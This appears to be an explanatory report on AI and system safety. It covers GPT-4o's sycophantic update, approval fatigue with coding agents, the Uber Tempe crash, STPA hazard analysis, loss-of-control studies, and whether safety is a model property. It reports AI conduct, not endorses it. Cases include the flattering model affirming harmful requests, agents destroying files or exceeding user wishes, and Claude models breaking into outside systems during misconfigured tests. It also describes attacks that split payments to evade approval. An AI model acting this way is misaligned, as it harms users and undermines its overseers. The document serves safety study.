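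The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it released the update. OpenAI's rules for its models already prohibited flattery, as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

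OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. It also said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release even when the measurements looked good.

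Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem together. This resembles the interaction accidents described earlier. OpenAI also admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

It is harder to say how much harm the update did. Bloomberg reported a test, also described in the newsletter *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them. The test shows that the model could encourage dangerous behaviour, but not that it harmed anyone.

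Ibrahim and colleagues discuss why vulnerable people might come to depend on such a system. A chatbot that sounds caring can win users' trust, and if it is also sycophantic, it may strengthen their beliefs and discourage them from questioning its answers. They worry that some users will replace human relationships with it. They cite early research suggesting that people who use chatbots more may also rely on them more emotionally, but say the effect of emotional attachment on reliance needs more study. Their account of how harm could occur is plausible, but it does not include an estimate of how many people have been harmed.

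### Approval prompts for AI agents

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request can prevent an accident if the user reads it. But people who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

Older software had a similar problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which few people paid attention to the permissions that apps requested during installation. The paper adds that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the request. For example, a user may approve an ordinary command to build a program without knowing that a malicious component will steal a password.

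Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfectly attentive user would do the same if 97 percent of the requests were harmless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one request for a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The dangerous request was planted as a test, and the command never ran. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

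Anthropic also gave the commands to an automatic checker that uses an AI model, and it blocked 89.0 percent of them. Adding human review would have raised this to only 89.6 percent, because the testers had refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this study. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to be careful. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop in refusals, because people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner. But even the early refusal rate of 17 percent is very low for a safeguard.

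The checker may do worse in real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In August 2026, it made automatic checking the default for new sessions on most non-enterprise plans.

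*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that also stands for the user's home folder, and deleted the folder instead. Of the harm and attack reports that showed whether people could recover from the damage, 40 percent described at least partly permanent damage. Public reports can't show how often such accidents happen, because people rarely report sessions that go well.

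Running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do less damage, can reduce the number of requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that sandboxing cut requests by 84 percent. But some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox, and many agents then ask to run them outside it. Zhong and colleagues report that these repeated requests lead people to turn the sandbox off altogether.

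Asking users for approval less often also helps only if the system still asks about the actions an attacker could exploit. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents that could make payments, assuming that each request made users more likely to approve the next one. When the agents asked only about amounts and new recipients, 31 percent of attacks succeeded, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. In another test, an attacker could always get around the rules by splitting a payment into small pieces, until the rules also limited the total.

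### When better usability makes a system safer

Confusing interfaces on medical equipment also kill people. A nurse who misreads a pump's display may give ten times the intended dose, and making the pump slower to use would not help. The international standard IEC 62366-1 therefore sets out a process for manufacturers to analyse and test the usability of medical devices as it relates to safety. The FDA rejected AECL's plan to keep the Therac-25's numbered error codes for a similar reason.

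Safeguards also need to be easy to use, because people switch off the ones that get in their way, as they do with oversensitive alarms. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, according to Anthropic. An emergency stop button should be large, obvious and quick to press.

So the objection is right that a system should nearly always be easy to understand and its safeguards easy to reach. But it doesn't follow that every action should be easy. The FDA official Ed Miller drew this distinction after the Therac-25 accidents, when he warned that a "user-friendly" interface is not necessarily a safe one.

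### Telling useful friction from useless friction

Friction is anything that makes an action slower or harder. A permission request is useful if the loss it prevents is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose a share d of requests are dangerous, people refuse a share c of the dangerous ones, each dangerous action would cost L minutes of work, and each request takes k minutes to answer. The request is worthwhile when

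dcL > k

If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and would destroy 10,000 minutes of work (about four weeks), then the average loss per request when people approve them all, dL, is one minute. If people refuse 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, asking them saves about 8 seconds per request on average, which is worthwhile if answering takes 5 seconds. If they refuse only 5 percent, asking saves 3 seconds and is no longer worthwhile. Unnecessary requests can therefore make the necessary ones less useful by lowering c, the share of dangerous requests that people refuse.

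A company can measure c by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did. If people miss nearly all of them, asking more often will probably not help. The company should first find out whether the requests contain enough information to judge the action. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently not just clicking "approve".

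The extra work of retyping the Therac-25 prescription was useful because it produced a second set of values to compare with the first. Pressing "P" to resume treatment after a fault gave the operator no new information. Removing that option without explaining the fault would have slowed her down, but she still wouldn't have known what to look for.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Under this scheme, the software always blocks the most dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests for approval should also show whether the user can reverse the action.

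Designers can often make an action reversible instead of asking the user to approve it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger, so people still need to approve some actions in advance.

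A chatbot may create friction by disagreeing with the user or suggesting that they talk to somebody else. People may dislike this at the time, so immediate ratings are a poor way to judge it. A developer could ask the same users several weeks later whether the advice had helped, and compare their answers with the original ratings. This follow-up would still miss anyone who had stopped using the product, including those it had harmed most.

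## How organisations and procedures make a system safe or unsafe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the car had a person in the driver's seat. Her job was to take over in an emergency, but she had a television programme playing on her phone.

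The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was on foot, and the car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. Later summaries sometimes differ from the NTSB's account. Kroll and colleagues, for example, write that the car failed to recognise a bicyclist.

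### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
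| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
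| 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |
| 0.7 after impact | The driver brakes |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or moving along another lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

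Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The designers relied on the driver to intervene, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

The delay may have mattered less than the design's limit on how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles an hour. After the crash, Uber made the limit four times higher. With the new limit and no delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 miles an hour.

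The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain found that a standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

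The brakes only needed to slow the car, because Herzberg was almost out of its way. According to a police calculation cited in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority, so that both systems could run together.

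### What the driver, the company and the state did

The driver looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid Herzberg or hit her more slowly.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The change removed a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or objected to the operator watching the television programme.

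Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager. Macrae, who reanalysed 48 public documents about the crash, adds that drivers reportedly felt pressure to maximise their miles, and that Uber had disbanded a team that specialised in testing the cars in difficult situations. Staff with a safety concern could not halt testing. The reports of pressure come from journalists'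 interviews, so they are weaker evidence than the car's data.

Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, so Uber did not submit one. Macrae reports that Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked the company's licences for breaking the state's rules. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited companies to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them. By the time the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 companies had submitted a report, while 62 had permits to test in California.

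### The control structure in Tempe

This is a simplified control structure for the Tempe test programme:

| Controller | What it directs | Information it receives | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steering and brakes | Radar, lidar and camera data | It lost Herzberg's path at each reclassification |
| Driver | The car, by overriding the software | Her view of the road, and a very late alarm | She was not watching the road |
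| Uber's managers | Drivers' duties and the software's design | Test data, and recordings they seldom watched | They relied on one person to stay attentive |
| Arizona's government | Permission to test | No safety plan from Uber | It treated a person in the car as enough of a safeguard |
| NHTSA | National vehicle standards, with none for automated driving | Voluntary reports | It had no process for judging a company's safeguards |

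Parts of Uber also failed to share important information with each other. Its trainers taught drivers to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met such people. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But the software's designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. Similarly, engineers on the Mars Polar Lander had seen false signals from its legs in a test, but the software did not allow for them.

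Each controller could have prevented the death or made it less likely. In Uber's simulation, its revised software, which remembers where an object has been and allows for jaywalking, braked more than four seconds before the impact. The driver could have looked up. Uber's managers could have kept the second person, left Volvo's braking on or installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The managers made all three of these changes before testing resumed.

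Arizona could have asked how Uber would keep its drivers attentive and what the car would do if they weren't. Pennsylvania introduced guidance of this kind four months after the crash. Under it, a company testing above 25 miles an hour needs either a second person in the car or extra training for the driver. The benefit of such a review is much less certain than the benefit of better braking, because nobody can simulate what an official would have noticed in Uber's application. The NTSB says that no comprehensive study has measured how well state rules work.

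Even the city could have helped prevent the crash. The strip between the two carriageways had decorative brick paving that looked like a path, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

### The driver as a moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues consider her an example of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is the person closest to a machine, who takes the blame when a larger system fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the organisations that designed and ran the system.

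The driver in Tempe fits this description only partly, because she could have prevented the death. She was trained, and investigators found no evidence that she was tired. Uber's rules banned phone use, and Arizona law bans watching video while driving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed she had not.

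The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which only partly explains it. The programme started playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the car's good driving that evening can't have led her to start it. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and may have learned from those trips that she would rarely need to do anything.

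An invented example shows how both she and Uber could be responsible. Suppose the software mishandles a crossing pedestrian once in 1,000 trips, or 50 times in 50,000 trips. If drivers are looking away 3 percent of those times, the cars will hit 1.5 people on average. If drivers are looking away 34 percent of the time, as she was, the cars will hit 17. Driving as she did is about 11 times as dangerous as driving with ordinary lapses. But if Uber had replaced her with a more typical driver and changed nothing else, it should still have expected to hit somebody. Emergency braking that prevented 85 percent of collisions would reduce the expected number with typical drivers from 1.5 to about 0.2.

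The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly influenced by drugs. It addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. The investigators therefore held the driver responsible but did not place all the blame on her. The term "moral crumple zone" better fits the nurse in Kroll and colleagues' other example, who has to catch a chatbot's mistakes but may not have the information to do so.

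### Hurry, bad news and familiar warnings

Kroll and colleagues describe how ordinary habits in an organisation, such as constant hurry, can produce hazards. When a project is late, people often make up the time by cutting safety work, because a missing check is much harder to notice than a missed deadline. On the night of the Chernobyl disaster, a safety test fell to a late shift because the plant had postponed it for many hours to give nearby factories enough power to meet their quarterly quotas. The late shift did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state.

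Organisations can also make a system unsafe by suppressing bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could seriously damage the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses caused by rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Their example from AI is Instagram, whose algorithms choose posts that will keep people using the app. Frances Haugen, a former employee of Instagram's owner, Meta, testified that the company's researchers had found significant effects on the mental health of teenage girls, and that the company systematically ignored these findings. The algorithms may have been doing what their designers wanted, so a test of how well they held people's attention would not have revealed the harm.

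People can also gradually get used to a warning sign when nothing bad follows it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. If a fault destroys one flight in 50, there is still a 62 percent chance that the first 24 flights will be uneventful, and the fault will seem less dangerous after each one. The Tempe driver had a similar experience when she looked away for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened.

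An organisation needs to do more than appoint an official critic. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the group knew that the disagreement was only a formality. They argue that critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Deciding in advance which concerns will stop the work also helps, because nobody then has to win the argument again under pressure. After the crash, Uber allowed any employee to request a suspension of testing. A stronger rule would let any driver stop a test, but only someone outside the testing team restart it.

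### Looking for hazards in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that Leveson and John Thomas developed for finding hazards before they cause a loss. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a safety constraint.
2. Draw the control structure.
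3. Take every control action, meaning anything one part of the system does to direct another, and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI model to estimate how likely each new patient is to become dangerously ill. The model uses the patient's age, symptoms, pulse, temperature and blood pressure. A nurse sees the estimate and decides which patients to put under close observation and which can wait.

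The loss is a death or lasting injury that earlier treatment would have prevented. The main hazard is that a patient who is becoming dangerously ill waits unobserved. The first constraint is that no such patient may wait unobserved. The second is that if one does, staff must find them within 15 minutes.

In the control structure, the company that makes the model decides when the model gives a warning. The hospital's managers decide how many nurses work each shift and whether they may overrule the model. The nurse decides where each patient goes. The nurse receives the patient's readings and the model's estimate, and the managers receive figures on waiting times. But if nobody tells the nurse or the company what later happened to the patients the model rated as low-risk, neither can find out that the model keeps missing the same illness.

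STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the nurse's decision to put a patient under close observation, they might be:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | A patient with early sepsis stays in the waiting room |
| Taken when it causes a hazard | A patient with a minor illness gets the last monitored bed, and a sicker one waits outside |
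| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | Observation begins an hour after the patient's blood pressure starts to fall |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The nurse ends observation after one normal reading, and the patient gets worse |

The analyst then looks for causes. The patient with sepsis may be in the waiting room because the model made a mistake. Or the model may have been right about readings that are now two hours old. The nurse may think "low risk" means the patient can safely wait, when the company meant only that the risk was low on arrival. The company may have released an update that gives fewer warnings, without telling the nurses. Or one nurse may have 40 patients and no time to look at any of them twice. Testing the model's accuracy would reveal only the first of these causes.

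Each cause suggests a requirement. The screen could show the time of the readings and hide the estimate when they are more than 30 minutes old. The company could be required to announce any change to the warnings before it takes effect. The managers could set a maximum number of patients per nurse, and ask a named doctor to check each month how the model had rated the patients who ended up in intensive care. Hiding old estimates would make the product slightly less convenient, and the extra readings would take nurses' time, so the hospital should test whether the department can keep up on a busy night.

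### What STPA has found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: one that personalises insulin doses, one that generates images for storyboards, and a Dutch model designed to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. In the sepsis project, they noticed that the team preparing the data might include information that reflects doctors' existing suspicions. A model trained on such data could do well in tests but warn doctors only when they were already worried.

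The control structure depends on the hospital's rules. Doctors control how the model is used if they may ignore its warning, but the model partly controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on it. The same model could therefore need different safeguards in different hospitals.

Across the three systems, a common cause of hazards was a lack of feedback between teams. For example, developers often use data that other people collected earlier, and have no regular way to report problems to the collectors. Rismani and colleagues found that STPA needed only a few adaptations for AI, and wrote a guide for people with no training in system safety. They showed that the method can identify plausible hazards, but did not measure whether it made any of the systems safer.

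Mylius applied STPA to a proposed arrangement for supervising AI agents inside an AI company and found that the method could identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

Mylius also reports a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of the company's services. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If each engineer spent half their time on it, the study took about five months of one person's work, which is a small effort if the conclusion is correct. But the pilot concerned the reliability of a service, not injuries, and it is easier to see how an analysis would have prevented an incident after the incident has happened.

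Two other studies used STPA to examine loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tabulated possible causes for a simple case in which people supervise a system containing an AI model. These include the failure of regulators and companies to set the necessary constraints. Barrett and colleagues expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than people.

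Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on documents published by real companies. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in an organisation's plans and one for examining how everyday variations in work add up.

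Carlucci and colleagues found that the published plans named somebody who could expand the use of an AI system, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. Companies may well have given somebody this authority without saying so publicly. Uber's staff reportedly could not halt testing, so this kind of gap can exist in practice.

People may stop an agent too late. If an agent acts every two seconds and a warning takes 30 minutes to reach somebody, the agent will take 900 more actions before anyone can respond. Making the warning more accurate would not shorten this delay.

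Safeguards can also weaken gradually. Managers may grant one reasonable exception after another, or leave the number of human reviewers unchanged while the agents produce more code. If 10 reviewers each spend 30 minutes on a change, they can check about 160 changes in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 480 a day, each change will get only 10 minutes, although the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews everything. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies regularly report figures such as reviewers' workload and the time between a warning and a response. They had no data from inside a company, so they could not tell whether this decline is happening anywhere.

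### How far to trust the method

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. According to Carlucci and colleagues, different analysts working from the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They answer that STPA at least records analysts' judgements so that other people can check them. This helps only with what the analyst wrote down, and a reader may not notice a controller missing from the diagram.

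An organisation can estimate how many possible causes of accidents it has missed by asking two teams to analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 causes and the other finds 30, and 20 of them appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's causes, so its 30 may be about half of all the causes, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 are probably missing. More will be missing if some causes are hard for both teams to see, which is likely if they have similar training.

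There is also little evidence on whether STPA works better for AI than other methods. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier work on systems without AI, in which STPA found hazards that other methods had missed, but they made no comparison of their own. A useful trial would have some teams use STPA and others hold an ordinary expert workshop, allow them the same number of hours, and count how many later incidents each team had predicted.

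Even a complete list of hazards does not oblige anyone to act. Uber's engineers had designed the car not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, so they would have learned nothing new from an STPA table containing that fact. The table could have helped if Uber had used it to assign someone responsibility for showing that drivers were watching the road, which Uber could have checked with recordings it already had.

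## Whether an AI model can be safe or unsafe by itself

A hazard analysis starts from a particular hospital or test programme. But an AI company has to decide whether to release a model before knowing how people will use it, and governments have to decide which models to regulate. Both decisions would be much easier if a model could be safe or unsafe by itself, the way a liquid can be flammable.

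### The phishing email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that with few exceptions it can't be. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks somebody into opening a malicious link or attachment. The argument has five steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on what somebody does with it. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as plenty of honest emails do. Only the attachment is malicious.
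2. The person making the request decides what the model sees. An attacker can ask for the email without showing the model the attachment.
3. A model that can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one has to treat them alike.
4. Refusing both would cost too much. A model that never helped with phishing would have to stop writing emails.
5. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

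If a model cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, it will refuse the same share of each. To refuse 90 percent of requests for phishing emails, it would also have to refuse 90 percent of requests for the marketing emails that resemble them. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of these requests came from an attacker, the model would turn away 9,999 honest users for each attacker it stopped.

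Disinformation works similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading stories caused 50 times as much vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise such stories for someone who wanted to mislead people. Their third example, biological weapons, is less convincing now. They argued that the information was already online and that the laboratory work was the difficult part. By 2026, Anthropic considered its best models' abilities in biology dangerous enough to need strong safeguards.

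Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also listed intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model does not have the information to tell whether somebody consented. Many developers instead make their models refuse to produce any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is worthwhile. The fourth step is therefore a judgement about trade-offs, and it comes out differently for nude images than for emails.

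The argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they do not claim that training models to refuse is useless.

The second step has weakened since 2024, because an AI agent that builds the web page, writes the email and sends it can see most of the fraud. An attacker can still divide the work between several accounts, but the company that runs the model can look for patterns across hundreds of requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

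### A model that was wrong about its surroundings

A model may also have false information about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

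Breaking into the systems would have harmed nobody in the simulation that the testers intended. A network setting turned the test into a real intrusion, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The model still mattered, because one that detected signs of a real network and stopped would have prevented the loss.

It was also hard to find out afterwards which setting the models had been in. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

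### Whether "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction

Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. People can state safety goals only for a system in use, and must then work out what those goals require of the model. A hospital can do this for a model that estimates how ill patients are, but a model that is supposed to do everything has no particular use from which to derive safety goals.

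Dobbe also cites Leveson's "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding functions until nobody fully understands what the program should do or must never do. When something goes wrong, they tend to add another layer instead of redesigning the system. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case, since even their makers cannot explain much of what happens inside them. For safety-critical work, the brief suggests simpler models that engineers can analyse.

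If claims about safety mean nothing without a context, then the claim that general-purpose AI is unsafe also means nothing. Yet Dobbe answers the question of whether it is fundamentally unsafe with "In some ways, yes." A more defensible claim is that nobody can show a general-purpose model to be safe for all its possible uses. A hospital that uses one only to rewrite appointment letters can analyse the hazards of that use as it would for any other component, though it has more to rule out because the model can also do many things the hospital doesn't need.

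Generality can also protect people. In Shin's radiology experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported a collapsed lung when somebody had asked only about a nodule. A model that could recognise only nodules could not have done this.

### The model as a place to intervene

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it or the way people use it. He thinks choosing well takes skill, and that ruling out either approach in advance doesn't help. He objects more to their title than to their argument, since they also want models to refuse some requests.

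His point matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these protections, and the company can't withdraw them. It controls only what it built into the model beforehand. There is then one less layer of defence against phishing, though email scanners will still catch some of it.

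### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model as two products, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained the safeguards when the first pair of models came out in June. If somebody asks Fable about certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the requests were harmless. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model and had let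 only a handful of organisations use it.

Safety doesn't depend on the model alone. If it did, Fable and Mythos would be equally safe, and Anthropic would have no reason to check who was applying for Mythos. The check supplies some of the context that the model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that a filter based only on the content of requests will block some honest users and let some attackers through, however strict it is. Asking people why they want the answer hardly helps, because they can lie, but proof that they work for a particular institution is harder to fake.

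The safeguards also create new interactions. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that version 5.1 of Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a programming test, although the tasks did not involve hacking. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack worked on the substitute model that the safeguards had switched to. Testing only the model that Fable and Mythos share would have missed this.

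But the arrangement also depends on a judgement about the model. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage" without safeguards. Nobody checks the identity of people who use a spelling checker, because it couldn't do comparable damage. Anthropic had to judge what the model could do for a great many possible users, most of whom it knew nothing about, before it could decide which safeguards to build.

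### Removing hacking skills from Kimi

The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on filters and changed the model itself. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

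It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The success rates below come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column gives the rough chance that an attacker with three different flaws to try could exploit at least one, assuming the results are independent.

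| Model | Flaws exploited | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 99.3% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But further training had raised the success rate 57 percentage points above Kimi K3's, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The removal would do little to hinder an attacker who needs only one way in.

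Most of the model's hacking skill probably came from its programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Defenders need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old software that nobody inspects. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the model has no separate hacking ability that Moonshot could remove. It also supports O'Keefe, because every copy of the weights has the reduction, though it is small. Somebody would need effort and knowledge to train the model on hacking material again.

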